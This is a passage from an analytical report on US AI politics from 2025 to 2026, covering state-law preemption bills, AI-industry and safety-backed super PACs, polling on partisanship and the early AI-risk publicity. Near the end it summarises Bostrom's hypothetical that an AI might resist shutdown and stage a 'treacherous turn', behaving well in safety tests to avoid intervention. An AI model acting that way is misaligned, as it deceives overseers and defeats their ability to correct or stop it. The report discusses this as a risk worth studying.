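| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | One national standard on catastrophic risk, overriding less state law than the June draft | Introduced in the House |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's private draft | Overrides some | Leaked, and the company promised to rewrite that part |

As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January, when a new Congress meets, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won control of that Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A blanket moratorium now looks very unlikely, but some Democrats have already accepted a limited one in exchange for federal rules.

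The narrowing had both advantages and drawbacks for AI risk advocates. The 2025 moratorium threatened every kind of state AI law, so the advocates had allies among musicians, parents and prosecutors. A national standard on catastrophic risk mainly threatens laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which were the advocates' own achievements. Musicians have no obvious reason to help defend SB 53. The FRONTIER Act might still be a good exchange for these laws, because it requires the independent audits that California's legislators dropped.

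### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political group that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future, the first big super PAC for AI, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the moratorium. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes its mission to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or help China overtake America in AI, and to oppose the people who support those policies. Leading the Future favours one national set of rules. Its main super PAC works with Think Big, which spends on Democrats, American Mission, which spends on Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI.

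Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047. NOTUS (2026) also names the AI search company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway, whom Scott Alexander had blamed more than anyone for the veto of SB 1047.

Press reports differ widely on the fund's size, mainly because they count different things. Leading the Future told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but this included affiliated nonprofits. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) used federal filings and found $50.8 million for the super PAC and its affiliated groups, of which $49.6 million was unspent at the start of 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by then and had doubled that by November.

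Former members of Congress started the rival network, Public First, in response. It says it wants stronger safeguards, and it also has one arm for each party. Its money comes largely from people connected with Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of federal records, found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit tied to the network. Sledge says Anthropic has barred the use of its donations on elections, but an Associated Press report in The Republic describes one of the network's super PACs as funded by Anthropic.

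Safety groups outspent industry groups in the primaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a tally by Transformer that put spending by late June at nearly $28 million for the safety groups and $22 million for the industry groups. This contradicts the usual picture of a rich industry far outspending a few poor advocates, at least for elections in 2026. One AI company's wealth accounted for much of the difference, and most advocates could not have raised that much.

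Public First opposed some candidates who wanted to regulate AI. In the Illinois primaries in March, according to The Republic, both networks opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy rules on AI and higher taxes on the rich. They also spent about $1 million each on opposite sides of a former congressman's comeback attempt. Public First's donors seem to have wanted fairly moderate regulation, and were willing to spend against people who wanted more.

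### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first big target. The Associated Press, in Newsday (2026), says his AI legislation had angered the group.

Reports of the spending differ because they count different groups. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's primary, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million of that opposing Bores, and Public First spent the other $13 million or so supporting him, which matches the figure in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. City & State (2026) gives $18 million for the pro-Bores side because it includes a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen,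 a cryptocurrency billionaire. Rogelberg's total of $27 million also counts all the groups that supported Bores.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. The industry could hardly take credit for the result, since Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and Rogelberg writes that he had been expected to win. Lasher then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that on protecting children, jobs and the environment, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you." He did not list catastrophe among these concerns, though he had campaigned on AI safety.

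Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about warning other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to them. Anyone who leads a push for regulation without consulting the industry can expect to become a target, but Public First wants those same people to expect help. Bores warned that the attacks would deter state legislators and members of Congress.

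Six members of Congress sponsored the FRONTIER Act at its introduction, a month after he lost, which suggests that the warning had not worked well. The bill offered companies some preemption in return, though, which made it safer to sponsor than RAISE had been. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also doubted that the result would make future candidates cower. But legislators who quietly decide not to write a bill leave no record, so nobody can say how many the campaign deterred.

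### November

By the general election, voters' anger about data centers had made AI companies awkward allies for candidates. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the Intercept's analysis, puts the network's general election spending at $7.4 million by 26 October, with $34 million left. It also reports that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

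Accounts of the results often combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, which makes the AI groups look much bolder than they were. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone to stop one Democratic senator's return. In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) put cryptocurrency spending for the whole cycle at $170 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that White's tracker counted $79 million of AI spending across 68 seats.

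The table below lists only the AI money in some of the closer races. The figures come from White, except the higher South Carolina figure, which comes from Stan. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

| Race | Who spent, and how | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Graham lost |
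| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Just over $1 million | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (Republican) | $810,000 | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
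| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

Republicans did badly across the country that night, so several of these losses probably had little to do with AI. South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money had become a liability. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a conservative state. Stan reports that on the same day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

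Most of this was public opposition to AI, and it gave AI risk advocates few direct victories. Their preferred candidate won in Colorado, but in Alabama their money went to a Republican who lost. Even voters who disliked AI did not rank it very high among their concerns. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 in importance. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. It had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so it could expect friendly treatment from many new and returning members whatever voters thought.

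### Whom the industry meant to stop

When the preemption campaign began, it was not aimed mainly at AI risk advocates. In May 2025 no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk. The laws that a moratorium would have immediately suspended dealt with matters such as faked images, imitations of artists and algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's broad 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending worried businesses that had never thought about superintelligence. A company that sells one product in fifty states has a reason to want a single set of rules, even without a debate about extinction.

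Leading the Future's general plan also had a precedent unrelated to AI risk. Sledge describes the group as one of several modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding friends and punishing critics in both parties. Andreessen Horowitz had also helped fund Fairshake. After Fairshake's apparent success, AI investors would probably have copied its method sooner or later. Their network's stated aims cover any policy that slows the industry, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

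Leading the Future was much more selective about whom it opposed than whom it supported. By the middle of 2026, Citation Needed's tracker showed that the network had spent about $16.5 million supporting candidates of both parties and $8 million opposing candidates, all of them Democrats. Practically all of that $8 million went against one state legislator, Bores, who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk. Dozens of legislators in other states had written AI laws on different subjects, and the network did not run a comparable campaign against any of them. Bores's bill was the obvious reason, though he was also a convenient example because he was running for an open seat in the country's media capital.

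Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws on advanced AI, and that none of this would necessarily have happened without that support. The timing fits his account, since the network appeared two months after New York's legislature passed RAISE and while SB 53 was still pending. But it is equally consistent with a reaction to the failure of the moratorium, which had shown investors that friendly senators were not enough. Kovacevich also isn't a neutral witness. His group had dismissed SB 1047 as science fiction, and it suits the rest of the industry to blame Anthropic for the expense.

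If AI risk advocates had stayed silent, an industry network would very likely have existed by 2026 anyway. It might have been smaller or started later, because many of the same investors learned to organise during the 2024 veto campaign, and there would have been no Anthropic-backed rival to outspend. But it would have had no reason to single out people worried about extinction. Its first target would more likely have been a legislator who wrote a discrimination law or a chatbot law. The evidence therefore supports the backlash claim as a prediction about AI regulation in general, but not about hostility to AI risk advocates in particular.

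Quiet work is different from silence, however. The RAISE Act was a fairly quiet bill, and Bores became famous mainly because Leading the Future advertised against him. A binding law with large fines provoked the industry, and advocates would have provoked it even if they had asked for one quietly. They could have avoided the attack by limiting themselves to research, advice and voluntary testing, but then they would have had no state laws to defend.

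Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior members of the administration kept track of who funded AI safety groups and dismissed much of what those groups told them. Private funding of experts was central to quiet work, so the quiet approach gave opponents an argument.

### Leicht's case for low salience

If binding bills provoke an expensive fight however quietly they pass, advocates must decide whether to then seek the public's help. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* is the most developed recent argument that they usually should not. Leicht expects voters to pay more attention to AI but thinks that most of the resulting politics will be about other things. Many people in AI policy assume instead that this attention will make politicians interested in AI and lead them to follow the public's views on AI policy.

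He starts from the premise that AI's effects are hard to see. Few people will credit AI for slightly faster growth or better drugs, but layoffs at a local factory or office make an easy story. Once job losses from AI become a prominent issue, people will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. There may be no clear sign of some of the worst dangers, such as biological attacks or models that act unpredictably, until something goes badly wrong. Many of the critics most willing to attack AI also think it is a scam, so it will be hard to interest them in the risk that it becomes too powerful.

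Politicians connect AI to whatever they already campaign on. Opponents of big corporations talk about it as corporate greed, and critics of social media companies talk about it as a continuation of what those companies already do. Whether Congress acts will depend on how voters feel about the economy and which grievance is in the news, and neither has much to do with how dangerous the models are. Majorities will form and dissolve for reasons that specialists cannot predict, so the resulting laws will be volatile. They will also be imprecise, because people with different grievances can agree on a slogan but not on the wording of a safety test.

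Leicht thinks attention is sometimes useful. Some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, can't pass without it, and it also helps people block policies they oppose. The moratorium's opponents ranged from Nashville musicians to people who expect AI to kill everyone, and they only had to agree that they disliked the moratorium. When Congress moved on to what it should do instead, the coalition began to divide. He thinks rules for the most advanced models need to be precise, and that a clumsy version could be worse than nothing, for instance by encouraging companies to keep their best systems for internal use. He says the same of international treaties.

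For subjects like these he recommends delay. Politicians often lead public attention instead of following it, and they have little stake in an issue before they take it up, so people with money can persuade them to talk about something else. The industry and its critics could even coordinate their political spending to do this, and use the time to reach a compromise. Where attention is unavoidable, he wants insiders to prepare policies in advance that politicians will find useful. Someone who expects a populist campaign over jobs could show likely leaders now that a higher corporate income tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI output, and better designed. If done early, this takes only some policy research and a few well-chosen conversations.

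The obvious objection is that a small group would decide when the public may have a say, and Leicht admits that this bothers him. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term and then let voters judge the result. He asks for a quiet period only until about the next presidential election.

Leicht's main example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the best-known democratic socialists in Congress. Some AI safety advocates had introduced them to the subject and influenced what they first said about it. Leicht accepts that this looks like success, but he thinks their wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, because AI companies fit its existing case against corporations so well. He calls the bill that followed "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea", and even sympathisers defended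 it only as a way to send a message. He would have preferred advocates to work out in advance what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose about AI and workers.

The example supports part of Leicht's argument. Sanders's prior beliefs seem to explain his interest better than any briefing could, and people will probably now judge a pause in AI development partly by what they think of socialism. But Leicht gives the bill practically no chance of passing, so its bad drafting could not have done much harm as law. He acknowledges that advocates who think a catastrophe is likely may reasonably accept an imprecise bill that gets the subject discussed.

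The 2026 elections fit Leicht's forecast better than his remedy, which was delay. Voters who turned against AI candidates were largely angry about data centers, and Lasher's list of things to protect included children and jobs but not humanity. But delay depended on the two networks holding back. Leicht had thought them best able to keep the subject quiet, yet they spent $21.3 million on one congressional primary. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

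### Whether companies compromise without pressure

Many advocates reply to Leicht that companies don't want regulation and will spend heavily to prevent it, so only public pressure can make them negotiate. Leicht calls this a rational response to an industry that refuses every compromise. He directs much of his warning at the companies, which might gain a few months without rules and then get far worse ones from populists. He recommends that advocates use the prospect of public anger as a threat while they bargain in private. He also rejects the comparison of AI safety groups to small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because the safety groups have money, good policy ideas and access to reasonable officials.

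The record of preemption favours the advocates' answer. Cruz offered a shorter ban with exemptions only after governors and attorneys general had objected in public. The June 2026 draft drew open criticism, and seven weeks later its sponsors had narrowed what it would override. In both cases the concessions followed public pressure, though that pressure did not have to come from a mass movement. In California, too, some of the companies that fought SB 1047 accepted a milder law after a year of public argument. The threat of raising the public's interest also loses its force if nobody ever carries it out, so somebody has to be willing to do so now and then.

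Pressure does not guarantee a good compromise. Technology executives wrote most of the promises in the White House accord of September 2026. The companies also differ. Anthropic was asking for some regulation before voters cared, partly from conviction and perhaps partly because it already did much of what the laws required. Leicht's private bargain is realistic with a company like that, but harder to imagine with investors who had just put up $50 million to defeat people like Bores.

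Leicht also argues that a mass movement would damage the moderates. He grants that radical groups can help moderate ones when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he expects opponents to trace both to the same donors. California offers some evidence against this view, because SB 1047 seems to have helped SB 53 even though the two were obviously connected. But SB 1047 was a bill, and street protests might well harm a group's reputation more than an ambitious bill does.

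He also points out that a movement needs a demand it can keep for years, whereas the right technical demands keep changing. A campaign built in 2023 around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of computing, would now be asking for something useless. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no such count for reductions in extinction risk. This is his best reason for leaving detailed rules to specialists, though it applies much more to a public campaign for a specific threshold than to a campaign for independent inspection.

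### The leaked Anthropic bill

In autumn 2026 Anthropic tried roughly the kind of private drafting that Leicht favours. It had been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also override some state laws.

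Before the end of October, Anthropic answered that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft had become public while the company was still showing it to congressional offices, when it most needed privacy, and the first organised objections came from people who shared its concern about AI risk. Leicht expects publicity to make policy less precise, but here it exposed an imprecise clause on the most contested question in federal AI policy, which private readers had either missed or failed to change.

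One leak is limited evidence, since newspapers can't report on drafts that stay secret. A year earlier, the Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence passed through Congress with hardly any notice because it placed no burden on any company. A bill that decides whether states may regulate the largest AI companies is harder to keep secret. By late 2026, rival companies, two well-funded political networks and dozens of advocacy groups all had reasons to want a copy, and any office that received one could pass it to a reporter.

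## Whether AI became a party issue: surveys and parliamentary speeches

The evidence that AI divided the two American parties comes mostly from national politics, where President Trump repealed Biden's executive order and his allies derided "AI safety". Surveys show much less division among local officials and voters. People on both sides of the argument about quiet work still tend to assume that the parties divided once AI was in the news. Defenders of quiet work blame publicity for the division, while those who wanted an earlier campaign think advocates should have reached voters before it happened.

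Elite partisan coding means that party leaders and elected officials take opposing positions on an issue, and mass partisan coding means that ordinary voters take their positions from their party. The elite includes people in very different situations. A president sets the party's line, a senator or governor can defy it but will face some political consequences, and a county commissioner may not know what it is.

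### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships the same questions in two surveys, including whether the government should regulate AI. The first survey, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents. The second, in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, had 504.

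| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points | −16 points |

Support rose in both parties, and the gap between them halved. If public attention by itself divided the parties, the gap should have grown. The second survey is a fairly good test of this because it took place after AI became famous but before Biden signed the order that gave Republicans a Democratic policy to oppose.

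The gap narrowed partly because Democratic support started so high that it had little room to rise. The share of officials who did not back regulation fell from 25% to 16% among Democrats and from 57% to 32% among Republicans, which are similar proportional drops of 36% and 44%. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the parties' changes, although their correction for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. It is safer to conclude only that support rose in both parties and the gap did not widen.

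The two surveys drew separate samples, so they can't show whether individual Republicans changed their minds, and some of the rise could have come from a different sort of official agreeing to take part. Because there were only two surveys, they can't show whether the gap kept narrowing or widened again after Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. They also can't separate ChatGPT's influence from that of the advocates, whose pause letter came out between the two surveys.

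Many officials probably did not hold these opinions strongly and might easily adopt their party's position later. Across both surveys, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so.

Republican and Democratic officials expected broadly similar effects from AI but wanted different policies. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans to 13 of the 15 policies. On a five-point scale, the modelled gap between the parties was about 1.7 points for a universal basic income and 1.3 for higher corporate taxes, but only 0.6 for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The parties had fought over taxes and welfare long before anyone proposed them as answers to AI. A safety rule that looks like an ordinary product standard therefore seems to have a better chance with both parties than one tied to issues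 they already dispute, as in Biden's order.

### Which party voters agree with

Many voters do not seem to take their views on AI from their party. In a July 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, 22% of adults agreed with the Democratic Party on AI policy, 23% with the Republican Party and 51% with neither (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). On each of the other eleven subjects Pew asked about, at most 33% chose neither party, and on the environment and climate 24% did.

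Other pollsters got similar results. An NBC News poll from March 2026, reproduced in The Greek Courier (2026), found that 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were, lower shares than for any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct it, called AI "up for grabs". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

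Some of the people who answer "neither" presumably don't know what the parties propose, while others know and dislike both. The polls don't distinguish these groups, but people who have never heard a party position could adopt one when they hear it, while those who have rejected both would be harder to persuade.

### Concern about AI, by party

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

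Overall concern held steady while the two parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republicans had been the more worried party since Pew began asking, but by June 2025 the two parties were almost equally concerned.

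Polls from 2026 suggest that the equal shares came from two trends crossing that summer, rather than from party no longer mattering. In an Annenberg survey described by ScienceBlog, many more Democrats than Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Labow reports a similar gap over whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that trust has changed even more.

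| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| 2024 | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | Pew Research Center |
| February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | Pew Research Center |
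| 2024 | Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | Pew Research Center |
| February 2026 | Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | Pew Research Center |
| 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | ScienceBlog |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The questions differ, so the table does not show a single trend. Still, gaps of more than 20 points in 2026 strongly suggest that opinion differed by party. Most Republicans nevertheless gave the worried answer to both of the last two questions, even though the Republican president opposed slowing AI down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of the president's handling of AI.

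The reversal over regulators probably has little to do with AI, since people were judging Biden's government in 2024 and Trump's in 2026. The change in trust in companies is harder to dismiss, because the companies had not changed hands. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in an Axios Harris poll and links it to the administration's promotion of AI and deregulation. The article goes too far in claiming that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year, not very far behind the Republicans' 44%.

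None of these questions is about catastrophe, but AP-NORC came closest when it asked how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important, with similar shares in both parties. The parties were further apart on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. A Fox News (2026) poll in May found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This is bad news for groups such as MIRI that want an international agreement to stop the most dangerous development. Republicans may share these groups' worry about losing control of AI but still reject such an agreement because of an older disagreement about working with foreign governments.

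### Concern and votes

AI can worry most people and still decide few votes. In the July survey, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic subjects made up 29% of answers, government ethics 9% and immigration 7%. AI fell below 4%, the smallest share Pew listed. In an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found after the election that 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option.

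CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) seems to contradict this, because its exit polls found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The results differ mostly because the questions differ. People can tell a pollster that a named issue mattered without ranking it against others, but when they have to pick one issue, they tend to pick prices. The first question measures concern, while the second comes closer to measuring salience in Culpepper's sense, which is importance relative to other issues. However, Reason argues that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, so some people who named the cost of living may have had data centers in mind.

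In the exit polls, most Republican voters did not want a data center in their own area, but most of them still voted Republican. Mills reports that a week after the election, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans had voted much alike in the places that restricted data centers. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Democrats who featured the subject in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, and Reason magazine suggests this was because they could no longer distinguish themselves from their opponents.

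One exit poll, however, suggests that AI could become a party issue. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, released a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage over Republicans on AI data centers among voters in closely fought areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The group has an interest in that result, and the lead is on data centers rather than AI risk. But if independent pollsters keep finding it, Democrats will have a reason to campaign on the subject, and Republicans may have a reason to defend the industry.

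So journalists and politicians have given AI a great deal of attention, but it has not yet decided many votes. Parties gain most from taking opposite sides on issues that do, so the surveys are limited evidence against the assumption that attention divides the parties. Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by the Miami Herald (2026), thinks either party could benefit if it persuaded the public that it had the right approach to AI. Both could also appeal to the same worried majority, as the two governors did.

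### Speeches in 33 parliaments

The United States has only two large parties, and its pattern may be unusual. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the American one, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words connected with AI and automation, then had a language model pick out the speeches that linked AI with work. The model also labelled whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. A human coder labelled 538 speeches as a check and agreed with the model on relevance in 97.8% of cases.

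AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The proportion of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to a little under 0.6%. The search was deliberately broad and caught some speeches about other kinds of automation, so the true share for AI is probably lower. The data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how much the release raised AI's share.

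Parties of different kinds gave AI and work about the same amount of attention but disagreed about its effects. Among radical-left speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten presented AI as a threat to work. Among liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right speeches, 80% to 86% presented it as an opportunity, although a speech could do both. Greens more often presented it as a threat, and social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally. The radical left mostly asked for regulation or restriction, greens were evenly split, and the other parties mostly asked for investment and faster adoption.

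Politicians divided over AI along familiar party lines while it took up less than 2% of parliamentary debate, so the division evidently did not require heavy attention to AI. They seem to have fitted the new subject into what their party already stood for, as Leicht also observed in American politics. Governing parties were also more inclined than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity.

Radical-right politicians may differ from their voters on AI. Earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, yet these parties' members of parliament talk about AI much as the mainstream right does. There is a similar division among American Republicans. Tech Brew (2025) describes the party's populist wing as increasingly at odds with the party's Silicon Valley supporters, and notes that Senate Republicans opened an inquiry into AI companies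 over child safety.

The study is about jobs, however, so it is indirect evidence on AI risk. Over half of the talk of threats concerned lost work and income, and the largest topic under regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work. Politicians could divide over these issues without taking a position on whether AI might escape human control.

### How leaders can divide before voters do

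Political leaders usually have to take positions before voters do. A president must decide whether to keep a predecessor's order, and legislators must vote on bills, whether or not their supporters have an opinion. Voters can follow a party line only after leaders have stated it clearly and repeatedly, the news has reported it, and the subject has come to matter enough for people to notice. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that on polarised issues people then tend to adopt the views of their own party's leaders and rely less on the arguments. People who follow politics closely would presumably adopt those views first.

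By late 2026 this process was only partly complete for AI. Presidents and presidential candidates had disagreed about it since 2023, but officials below them had not divided along party lines. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, nearly every senator voted to drop it, and the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party. Trump himself signed an order on testing AI models in June 2026. Republican voters who wanted to follow their party would have struggled to say what its position was. This may explain the 51% who agreed with neither party just as well as independent thinking does.

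Advocates who kept quiet for fear of partisanship overestimated how quickly attention to AI would divide voters by party. Their critics also can't claim that it was too late by 2023 to reach voters of both parties, because more than three years later about half the public had still not found a party they agreed with on AI. Voters may still divide by party over the issue.

Several kinds of evidence would show that AI had become a party issue. The share of people answering "neither" would shrink as Democrats and Republicans each named their own party. The gap between the parties would be widest among people who follow politics closely. In experiments, support for a safety rule would depend heavily on whether researchers called it a Democratic or a Republican proposal. People surveyed more than once would change their opinion of AI to match their party, not the other way round. Votes on AI in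 Congress would follow party lines, and members who broke with their party would face trouble in their primaries.

A change of party in the White House would provide another test. If Democrats regained confidence in federal regulators under a Democratic president while Republicans lost it, the reversal Pew found between 2024 and 2026 would look like ordinary loyalty to their own party's president. If the parties' voters still disagreed about AI companies and how fast AI should develop, that loyalty would not be enough to explain the disagreement.

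## The publicity of 2014 to 2018 and what it left behind

There is no direct evidence for the early-framing claim, because it concerns a campaign that nobody ran. But AI risk did get a lot of publicity between 2014 and 2018. A philosopher's book on the subject became a bestseller, two very famous men warned of catastrophe, thousands of researchers signed open letters, and California's legislature endorsed a list of principles that mentioned existential risk. If this publicity had given people a lasting way to think about the subject, party loyalty probably would not have erased it, since half of American adults still agreed with neither party on AI in 2026.

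### A book, two celebrities and two open letters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop anyone switching it off. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during safety tests because it has worked out that its testers would otherwise intervene. The book is dense, and Bostrom wasn't campaigning. Some of its most important readers were in Silicon Valley, including Sam Altman, who recommended it in early 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI.

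The celebrity warnings were mostly unplanned. In October 2014 Elon Musk, answering a question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared building AI to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told a BBC interviewer that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He had already co-written a newspaper article on the subject that May with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists both Musk and Hawking, along with the film *Ex Machina*, among the reasons that AI safety got more mainstream attention in 2014.

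Tegmark had helped found the Future of Life Institute that year. It was still run by volunteers when it published its first open letter on 11 January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter was deliberate publicity, but its audience was mainly other researchers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called AI's potential benefits huge and recommended more research on making systems do what people want. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who both doubted the alarming scenarios, could sign it alongside Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jensen Huang of Nvidia could sign it too. *AI Magazine*, a journal for people in the field, printed the text as a letter to the editor.

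The press covered the letter anyway. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists 15 outlets that did, from the Financial Times to Live Science. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million, which it spent on research grants.

The institute's second letter, in July 2015, was a proper public campaign, but it was about weapons. It called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Russell had the idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and he and another AI researcher, Toby Walsh, announced the letter at a press conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) counted signatures from over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the purpose was to "help move the UN talks along", and an international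 coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was already working for a ban.
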